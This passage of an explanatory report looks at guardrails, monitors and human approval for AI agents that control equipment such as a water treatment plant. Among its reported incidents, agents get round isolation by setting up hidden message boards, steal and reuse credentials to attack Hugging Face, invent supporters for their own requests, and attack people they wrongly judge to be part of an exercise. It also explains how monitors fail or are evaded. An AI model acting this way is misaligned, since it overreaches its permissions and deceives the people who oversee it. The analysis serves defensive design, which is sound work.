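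At the plant, the gateway should be able to check work orders, the shift log and alarm states. If a record is missing, it should ask the operator, because a missing work order is weak evidence in the middle of the night. A short form on the operator's phone, with the location, reason and expected end of the repair, would cover most emergencies.

Some people will still skip the form when water is running down the street. The record is also useful only if the agent can't write to it. The agent in the AISI test invented supporters for its request, and an agent with access to the plant's maintenance system could file its own work order.

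### Valid credentials for the wrong purpose

A credential shows which account is acting but not why. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the package store so that they could install software. The agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any weakness. A check of the account's permissions alone would have let the messages through.

The usual remedy is to give each agent its own short-lived credential for a single job. At the water plant, the agent might be able to upload a program to a controller only while a work order for that controller is open. If the agent is hijacked when no work order is open, it can't change the dosing program.

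OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work when it rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board in the same store, this time without a credential, because the store didn't require one to create folders. Someone who tightens an agent's permissions therefore also has to check what the equipment lets the agent do without logging in.

Permissions also can't be used to distinguish a tested `dose_v8` from an untested one, because an agent needs the same permission to install either. The plant therefore still needs a list of approved programs or a simulator.

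### Harm spread over many steps or agents

Sequence rules and models such as ProbGuard can connect several steps by one agent, but they help less when the steps are split among different agents. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found working credentials and posted them on the message board. The next day it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and other agents copied the method. A different agent then ran its own commands there, and hundreds more joined in. A monitor that judged each agent only by its own history would have evaluated one part of the attack at a time, though many of those parts were alarming by themselves.

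At a plant, a harmful change could consist entirely of ordinary actions. Suppose the gateway lets each agent raise the chlorine setpoint by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre an hour. Ten agents acting within this limit can together raise it by 1 milligram per litre in an hour, which doubles the normal dose. This could happen without any coordination if all ten are responding to the same faulty sensor.

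The simple remedy here is to put the limit on the dosing pump, so that it covers the total change no matter how many agents contribute. Harm that can't be measured as a simple total requires a joint record of what all the agents have done, and something has to interpret that record. METR's inquiry gives an idea of the work involved. Three investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, and they still expected that their analysis contained errors they hadn't caught. An engineer could quickly read all 33 of the small plant's daily calls, but the large utility has 100,000 a day and would need another model to read most of them.

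### Changes that make a baseline stale

A baseline describes the plant and its agents as they were when the software recorded it. If the utility replaces a pump with one that runs 10% faster, normal readings start to look unusual. The operator may learn to ignore the resulting alarms. Or someone may reset the baseline in a hurry, and whatever else is happening at the time, including any malicious activity, gets recorded as normal.

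People's judgements become outdated in the same way. AISI accepted the risk of open internet access when testing earlier generations of models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

An update to its language model can change an agent's behaviour more than a new pump changes a plant's. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This improvement suggests that a baseline of Sol's behaviour could be a poor guide to Astra's, and another update might make behaviour worse.

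The utility should treat a model update as an engineering change. It could run the new version without write access and record a fresh baseline before letting it control anything. But the maintenance agent makes only 33 calls a day, so it takes a month to make a thousand. Even then, the baseline might contain no program uploads, the calls that matter most, because the agent uploaded only four programs in six months. Software that updates its baseline continuously avoids the wait, but a gradual change for the worse then becomes part of the baseline.

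### Errors that the monitor shares with the agent

When one language model checks another, both may misread the same sentence in the same way. The risk is presumably greatest when the two come from the same company or are the same model.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that it "would often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the review did not make clear that this was malicious. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, where the approval came from other attackers. METR did not catch either reviewer in an outright lie. It thought that better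 prompts would have helped, but also that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasons may accept bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted its stated reasons could have allowed the attack as part of an authorised test. Similarly, an agent at a water plant might wrongly conclude that it is connected to the training simulator and experiment with the dose.

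Using a monitor from a different company should keep the agent and monitor from sharing errors peculiar to one model. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers, so a different provider doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. Checks without a language model have much less in common with the agent. A calendar rule gives the same answer regardless of how the request is justified, and the pump manual doesn't affect a chlorine sensor's reading. But these checks can't be used to judge whether a new program is a reasonable way to fix a surging pump.

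Models can also deliberately evade a monitor, though OpenAI's evidence of this for GPT-6 Astra comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so.

### A monitor that is slow or unavailable

Even a correct verdict is useless if it reaches the gateway after the pump has responded. Since July, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. That is a reasonable goal for a research laboratory, and far better than the three days between the first unsanctioned actions in the AISI test and their discovery. At the water plant, a 30-minute delay would be short enough to keep the slowly filling tank from overflowing but far too long to stop a change to the dosing pump.

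Monitors also stop working, and not always at random. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning for readers. The Record reports that during the AISI incident this model appeared to refuse, with a message that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering or compromising accounts. The summary later resumed. If it did refuse, reviewers lost part of the record because of the content they most needed to examine.

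Something similar could easily happen at a plant. A storm that breaks a water main may also cut the connection to a cloud-based guardrail, so the guardrail is unavailable when the operator sends the most unusual commands of the year. A guardrail with 99.9% average availability is still down for nearly nine hours a year, and it would provide much less protection than that average suggests if most of those hours fell in emergencies.

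The utility can run its fastest checks on a computer at the plant, with backup power, and leave only the slower ones to a cloud service. It can also test the monitor regularly with a harmless command that should raise an alarm. OpenAI is adding automated probes for a similar purpose. A daily test would reveal a gateway that had crashed or been installed without any rules loaded. It would not show that the gateway could recognise a command unlike the test, or that the gateway would still be running during the storm.

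### When layered checks fail together

People who defend these products reasonably reply that no sensible plant relies on a single classifier, and that a command that gets past one check may not get past the next. OpenAI draws the same conclusion from the Hugging Face incident and calls for overlapping, independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

The arithmetic is attractive. If two checks each miss 10% of malicious actions and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. "Independent" is a strong condition. It means that the second check does just as well on the actions the first one missed as it does on all the others. In general,

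*share missed by both = m₁ × q*

where *m₁* is the first check's miss rate and *q* is the share of those misses that the second check also misses. With independent errors, *q* is the second check's ordinary miss rate, 10%. If the checks share some weaknesses and *q* is 50%, the pair misses 5%. If *q* is 100%, the second check adds nothing.

Adding more checks doesn't help with malicious actions that every check misses. Suppose 4% of malicious actions come from a laptop in the pump house that none of the checks covers. Each check misses 10% of malicious actions overall, and its errors on the other 96% are independent of the other checks' errors. Adding checks then brings the combined miss rate closer to 4%, but never below it.

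| Number of checks | Missed if all errors are independent | Missed if no check covers the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.02% |

A utility in the right-hand column would gain almost nothing from a third product. It should deal with the laptop.

A single fault can undermine several checks at once. An unfiled work order causes errors in every check that relies on work orders, and a model update makes every baseline for that agent out of date. If a plant has only one internet connection, losing it cuts off all of its cloud guardrails, even if they come from different vendors.

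OpenAI's layers had this kind of weakness. The company had tried to separate its agents from one another and, with a second barrier, to keep them off the internet. Both barriers depended on the package store, and the agents got around both by misusing it. The AISI incident is more encouraging. No automated check stopped the malicious code, but the project's maintainer did. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither person depended on AISI's systems, so a gap in AISI's monitoring did not weaken their judgement. AISI still considers the margin narrow in several of the cases because it depended on people being alert. AISI (2026) concluded in October that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

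At the water plant, the gateway and the safety system are probably the closest to independent. A stolen password or a planted sentence can defeat the gateway without affecting the safety system's separate chlorine sensor or the switch on the pump's power supply. But the safety system acts only above 4 milligrams per litre, so the two miss rates can be multiplied only for overdoses that large. Only the gateway can stop a malicious dose of 3 milligrams per litre.

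Published tests mostly score one guardrail at a time, and *q* can't be calculated from two separate miss rates. To estimate it, a utility would have to run the same staged attacks against both checks and count how many both missed. If each check missed 10% of 1,000 attacks, about ten joint misses would be consistent with independence, while 50 would mean that *q* was 50%. The estimate would probably still be too low, because the staged attacks would leave out routes the testers hadn't thought of.

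The 1% also applies to a single attempt. If an agent makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI's agents were persistent in this way. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Catching 99 attempts out of 100 would protect a plant only if an early detection ended the attempts. OpenAI had an early detection on 27 June, but the run continued.

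## What should happen when a guardrail objects, and who decides?

A guardrail's objection is only useful if a suitable response follows. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and had traced its cause, but the test run continued because on-call staff advised that it need not stop. In a plant, the strongest response isn't always the safest, and the person best placed to choose one may be asleep when the alert arrives.

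The responses below run from mildest to strongest.

| Response | At the water plant | Cost if the objection is wrong | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Record the dosing call and let it through | Almost none | Software |
| Alert | Let the call through and tell the operator | An interruption | Software |
| Hold for approval | Keep the call waiting until somebody answers | A late dose or a late repair | The operator, or the engineer for a new program |
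| Reduce permissions | Remove the agent's write access but let it keep reading | Staff do the agent's work | Software, with the operator restoring access |
| Isolate the agent | End its session and withdraw its credentials | A job left half finished | Software or the operator on duty |
| Isolate equipment | Disconnect the SCADA server or a controller | The operator loses the screen and remote control | The operator together with the security team |
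| Stop the process | Switch off the dosing pump or the river pump | Untreated water, or none | The operator, or the safety system at a fixed limit |

Reducing permissions is probably the most useful response for a plant, though vendors tend to advertise it less than blocking. An agent that still has read access may help explain what went wrong, and the pumps keep running under their ordinary controllers. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and that the agent never be able to change its own privileges.

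Isolating the agent is harder when it is in the middle of a job. Suppose the maintenance agent has muted the chlorine alarm, and the gateway ends its session before it uploads the new program. The alarm still stays muted until the hour runs out. The gateway therefore needs a record of what the agent has changed and a way to reverse it, which here means turning the alarm back on. It should do this through a fixed procedure, because relying on the suspect agent to reverse its own changes would defeat the purpose of isolating it.

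### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Disconnecting an office computer usually protects it and interrupts somebody's work for an afternoon, but a physical process continues when its computers stop. The water plant's tank holds 240 cubic metres at its normal level of 3 metres. If a guardrail switches off the river pump, a town drawing 60 cubic metres an hour would empty the tank in four hours. Pressure in the pipes then falls, fire hydrants stop working, and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks, which might be the harm an intruder intended.

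Other processes leave less time. A chemical reactor may need its cooling pump most when something has gone wrong, and opening a breaker to protect a substation can cut off a hospital. Engineers who design a safety instrumented system work out a safe state for each hazard in advance. A guardrail that flags a strange login has not done that analysis, so it should only be able to trigger stops the engineers have already designed. For the chlorine dose, the designed response might be to return to the old fixed program at 1 milligram per litre.

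In their principles for AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners ask that every process using AI have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. They also want owners to set thresholds in advance for when the plant stops using the AI, and to write down how to bypass or replace it.

Manual control is the weaker of these two fallbacks. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, a figure the industry group OT Cyber Coalition has cited. Some of the other 85% may have been able to manage partly, or for a day, but even 48 hours is short compared with an investigation. At the water plant, manual operation means somebody stands by the tank day and night with a chlorine test kit, and a small utility may have three people who know how to do it.

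AI could make this worse. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on it may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A guardrail that can disconnect the control system depends on operators still having those skills.

### When the monitor itself is down

A gateway that has crashed can't check calls, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens to them. Engineers say a check fails open if it lets every call through when it is down, and fails closed if it blocks them all.

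In the base-rate example, the large utility's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and one action every ten days is malicious. Suppose the utility's monitor is down for 0.1% of the year, at random times. Failing open would let through about one malicious action every 27 years. Failing closed would block about 36,500 benign actions every year. If a malicious action that gets through costs $10 million, failing closed is cheaper only when blocking a benign action costs less than about $10 on average.

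The apparent case for failing open depends mostly on the assumption that outages are random. An intruder who can crash the monitor, or who waits for a storm to cut its connection, can attack during an outage, when a gateway that fails open gives no protection. A gateway that fails closed lets an intruder who can crash the monitor stop the agents, which is a serious problem if the plant can't run without them and a nuisance otherwise.

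The cost also varies widely around the $10 average, depending on the action. It costs almost nothing to delay a request for last week's flow data by an hour, or to delay most program uploads until the engineer is available. A correction to the dose is more urgent, but the dosing controller makes the small corrections itself. The water plant can therefore let its agent's writes fail closed, provided that the operator's own commands take a path that doesn't depend on the gateway. Otherwise, a gateway crash would block both the agent and the one person who could deal with the consequences.

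There should be exceptions for actions that are dangerous to omit. If an agent has authority to request an emergency stop, that request should probably go through even when nothing can check it, because the threshold for blocking such a stop was already very high. ASD's ACSC and its partners don't directly discuss a failed monitor. Their closest advice is that agents should stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain, and should keep partly working when some of their functions fail. Under that advice, the water plant's agent would keep reading values and drafting recommendations during the outage.

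### An agent that can reboot a running process

Researchers have begun to test whether software could choose among the stronger responses by itself. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, describe a defender for a small industrial network built at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. The network has two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two controllers and two water tanks, all of them software. The defender is a small neural network, not a language model, and it learned by trial and error which responses led to the lowest penalty.

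An attacker starts in the office part of the network, finds the three supervisory computers, breaks into one, learns how it controls the tanks and then tampers with them. The defender can't observe the attack directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each supervisory computer and one for each controller. It then chooses to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and gives it new credentials and a new network address, but can interrupt the process for a while.

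To learn what an attack looks like in those six numbers, Le and Stadler ran the network for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days. The full model would have needed about 100 million measurements, so they simplified it to make the traffic depend only on the attacker's latest action. The best version of the defender keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them with each new set of counts.

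The defender tries to minimise a total made up of these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into a computer | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned the computer's control patterns | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank's process | 10 per period |
| Defender resets a computer | 2 |
| Defender resets a tank's process | 3 |

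With these penalties, a defender comparing one more period of possible damage with one reset would reboot the tank's process once the chance of corruption passed 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. The researchers chose these figures rather than taking them from a plant. Under them, rebooting the process in every period carries a penalty of 3 a period, much better than the 10 for leaving it corrupted, although no real plant could run that way. If a needless reboot of the dosing process meant that untreated water reached the town, the penalty might be closer to 30 than to 3, and the best strategy would be to reboot far less readily.

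Le and Stadler tested the trained defender on the emulated network against three types of attacker: one that heads straight for the tanks, one that explores first, and one that avoids computers the defender has recently reset. They ran 20 tests per attacker, each lasting 100 periods. Although the defender had only six packet counts to work from, its total costs were close to those of a defender that could see everything the attacker did. A simpler version of the defender did slightly worse with four periods of history than with one.

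Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best defender updates its guesses with a model of the system that already includes how the attacker behaves. A real intruder might behave differently. Le and Stadler didn't test other networks or other types of attack.

The more serious gap for a plant is that every test contained an attack. Le and Stadler report total costs rather than the number of needless reboots, so the results don't show how often the defender would reboot a tank on an ordinary day. With 2,880 periods in a day, even one mistake in 1,000 would mean about three needless resets daily. They acknowledge that they didn't include operational safety, which would restrict what the defender may do, and plan to add it when they test on industrial equipment. Until then, the experiment is evidence that traffic counts can reveal an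 attacker's progress, but not yet that software should be allowed to reboot a live process based on them. Pogorelec suggests a more modest use, a screen that shows an operator the probability that an intruder has broken into each machine.

### Automatic responders against people

A second Swedish experiment did measure the harm done by acting on false alarms, though on an office network. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) attacked a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Each defender could turn off a machine or cut its traffic to other parts of the network. The score added up the damage from the attack and the disruption caused by the defence, weighted by each machine's importance.

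The table gives the average costs with the simulated employees present. The "focused" attacker followed the quickest route to a payroll server, while the "exploratory" one chose machines more randomly.

| Defender | Focused: attack damage | Focused: disruption by the defender | Focused: total | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
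| Learned defender | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned defender trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the focused attacker, doing nothing led to less total harm than using any of the automatic defenders, which reduced the damage from the attack but caused much more disruption than they prevented. People let the attacker get further than the software did, but their total was by far the lowest of any active defender because they ignored most false alarms. Against the exploratory attacker, which compromised more machines, people did about three times better than the best software.

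Only five people took part, three against one attacker and two against the other, so their averages are rough. The attack took two hours, which gave them time to read logs. The model in the Booz Allen test got from break-in to control systems in 16 minutes, and people might have done much worse at that speed. The costs reflect a network whose owner valued availability highly, as most plant owners do.

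An experiment by Nyberg and colleagues is encouraging for automation. They trained two versions of the same defender, one on error-free alarms and one with a 1% rate of false and missed alarms for each type of attack step. The second version learned to wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the first, and its losses against the focused attacker were less than half as large. Training a responder only on clean data in effect teaches it to trust every alarm.

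### What human approval can and can't do

Holding an action for a person to approve is a workable compromise only if that person has time to decide, is still reading the requests, and can see the relevant facts.

How long a person has to review a held action depends on the process. If a slowly filling tank will overflow in two hours, the operator has time to ring the engineer and inspect the valve. A held program upload can usually wait until morning. But a hold also keeps the process in its present state, which is sometimes unsafe. If chlorine is falling and the agent's correction waits an hour for someone to answer their phone, the guardrail causes the town's water to be poorly disinfected. Every hold therefore needs a time limit and a safe default for when it expires. For a new program, the default might be refusal, and for a falling dose, it might be a switch to the old fixed program.

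Most designs assume operators can give alarms more attention than they actually can. If the large utility's classifier raises 100 false alarms a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them takes one person more than eight hours a day. CISA and its partners also treat false alarms as a safety problem, because they add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further mistakes. They advise owners to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

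In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tried to measure how often a guardrail intervenes. They work for Pheo, the company that makes the gate they tested. The gate sorts each command into one of 33 types and uses fixed rules to decide whether to hold it. When a coding agent installed 53 Skills, the instruction packages that agents can load, the gate intervened 170 times, or 3.2 times per Skill. If the owner let routine commands run unattended, 25 interventions would remain, or 0.5 per Skill. Those 25 involved actions that the gate never lets an agent take unattended, however good its record, such as running code fetched from the internet.

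An 85% cut in prompts would make approval much more bearable, but all of the cut comes from a category called ordinary shell commands. The gate also puts commands it doesn't recognise in that category, so an owner who stops reviewing it stops reviewing the unrecognised ones too. A plant could more safely decide what to review by the kind of access. Reads would run unattended, and every write to a controller would need either a rule that permits it or a person's approval. The study counts prompts and didn't measure whether anyone got tired of them. However, Taneja and Weber cite the developers of the OpenClaw agent, who acknowledge that once prompts arrive faster than users can read them, users switch to unattended mode and so stop reading them altogether.

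The gate drops a prompt once the agent has built up a good record, and its default is ten approvals in a row without a rejection. Taneja and Weber argue that their own default is far too low. If an agent's true failure rate is *ε*, the chance of *N* clean results in a row is (1 − *ε*)*ᴺ*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that *N* clean results can't rule out with 95% confidence:

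*(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05*

For *N* = 10, *ε* is 25.9%, so ten clean approvals can't distinguish a reliable agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 clean approvals in a row, and ruling out 2% takes 149. Since each rejection resets the count, an agent that fails 5% of the time would need about 392 reviews on average to reach a run of 59.

The maintenance agent at the water plant uploaded four programs in six months. At that rate, 59 clean uploads would take more than seven years, and the utility would have replaced its language model several times by then. The agent can't build a long enough record on rare, dangerous actions to justify ending their review, and those are the actions operators care most about. More approvals also wouldn't remove the record's bias, because it covers only what happened while a person was checking, and a clean run may be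 due more to the reviewer than to the agent.

Human reviewers can miss most of the dangerous commands they see. In the Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped fewer than one in seven. Boredom explains some of this, but even an attentive approver often lacks the information to make a sound decision. A request that shows only `upload_program(controller="dosing", file="dose_v8")` and two buttons doesn't mention the muted alarm or what `dose_v8` changes. The engineer would need to see the difference between the old and new programs, the operator's original request, the agent's recent steps and the current chlorine reading. That reading should come from a source the agent can't alter, because an intruder might have falsified the usual screen. The agent's explanation may help, but it is the least reliable part of the request.

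Approving a plan in advance has a similar weakness. In another test by Taneja and Weber, an agent followed written installation instructions and ran 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the instructions, and 50 were of a type the instructions didn't include. None of the 50 was of a more dangerous type than those in the instructions, so the improvisation was mostly harmless. Still, an engineer who approves a written procedure for replacing the dosing program hasn't approved the commands the agent will send, so the final write to the controller needs its own check.

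### Government advice and binding law

US and allied agencies have published a good deal of advice on these choices, nearly all of it voluntary. CISA and its partners remind owners that safety and cybersecurity regulations still apply to plants that use AI.

| Guidance | Main advice on responses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for AI in OT, December 2025 | Limit AI's active control without a person involved; keep a way back to ordinary automation or manual control | Voluntary |
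| Joint guidance on AI agents, 2026 | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions; cut permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Voluntary |
| Practices for control incidents, October 2026 | Plan responses to defined scenarios and enforce them automatically; be able to block, contain or terminate agents quickly | Voluntary, mainly for organisations that train or test agents |

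The December 2025 principles cite safety and delay as reasons to limit AI's active control. CISA and its partners warn that when AI influences a process directly, a problem can escalate before the operator notices it. They also say that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require and that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems, so a utility may not find a recognised standard that fits.

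ASD's ACSC and its partners are more specific about approval, which they say is needed for actions such as resetting systems, connecting out of the network and deleting important records. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed. An automatic defender like KTH's would break the advice on resets every time it acted, although the guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models.

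NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance that defined control incidents, leans further towards automation. NIST and its partners want organisations to rehearse their responses, test the controls before relying on them, and verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. After OpenAI's tests restarted on 7 July, agents had a new message board within a day, which illustrates the need for that last practice.

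The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if the developer intends it to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Developers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, which includes letting a person override the system or halt it in a safe state.

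An agent that sets a town's chlorine dose could well fall under these rules. A gateway that only detects intruders probably doesn't, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A product that blocks both intruders and dangerous doses would be harder to classify.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set these high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A utility in the EU should check the amended text to see whether the duties already bind its suppliers.

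### Machine speed or people in charge

The main argument for automatic response is that attackers now move quickly. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that the FBI's director promoted a six-step programme called Countershift on 1 December, a day after CISA's alert on attackers' AI agents. FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01* cites one security firm's finding that data theft took 72 minutes in the fastest 25% of intrusions it investigated in 2025. An attacker that fast could be gone before anyone approves a response. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, describes similar advice from CISA, which wants tighter access controls and "advance authorization".

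The main argument for having people decide is that guardrails raise false alarms. If every alarm at the large utility automatically rebooted a process, there would be about 100 reboots a day. An attacker who learned what triggered the reboots could also cause an outage without reaching a controller. People are slower, but those in the Swedish test were much better at not intervening when no action was needed.

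The FBI proposes that people make these decisions in advance. The owner of a service and the people who protect it agree which protections act automatically, who may act without waiting, and which decisions stay with whoever has authority over the service. Protections can then withdraw a stolen credential or isolate a system under the conditions they have set. People remain responsible for the choice, but they make it without time pressure and with the engineer present.

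This is sensible, and it partly resolves the apparent conflict with the advice to require approval for high-impact actions. But approving a rule in advance means approving it for situations nobody has imagined, such as an alert that arrives during a flood. The FBI's examples also concern services like an online payment page, where an unnecessary block annoys customers. Isolating a SCADA server could have more serious consequences, even under agreed conditions.

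The harm a mistaken response would do is a better guide than speed to which responses a plant should automate. Holding a call, removing an agent's write access and returning to the old dosing program are easy to reverse, so the water plant can let software do them at once, even if most of the alarms are false. Disconnecting the SCADA server or stopping the river pump should wait for the operator. If waiting is too slow for some hazard, a physical limit with its own sensor should handle it. The night operator should have clear authority to disconnect the agent without phoning a manager first.

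The FBI suggests trying two protections on one service and then repeating an everyday task to confirm that the service still works. The water plant could do this by cutting off its agent on an ordinary day and checking that the tank fills and the chlorine stays at 1 milligram. It should repeat the exercise every few months, because the longer the agent does the work, the less certain it is that the plant can manage without it.
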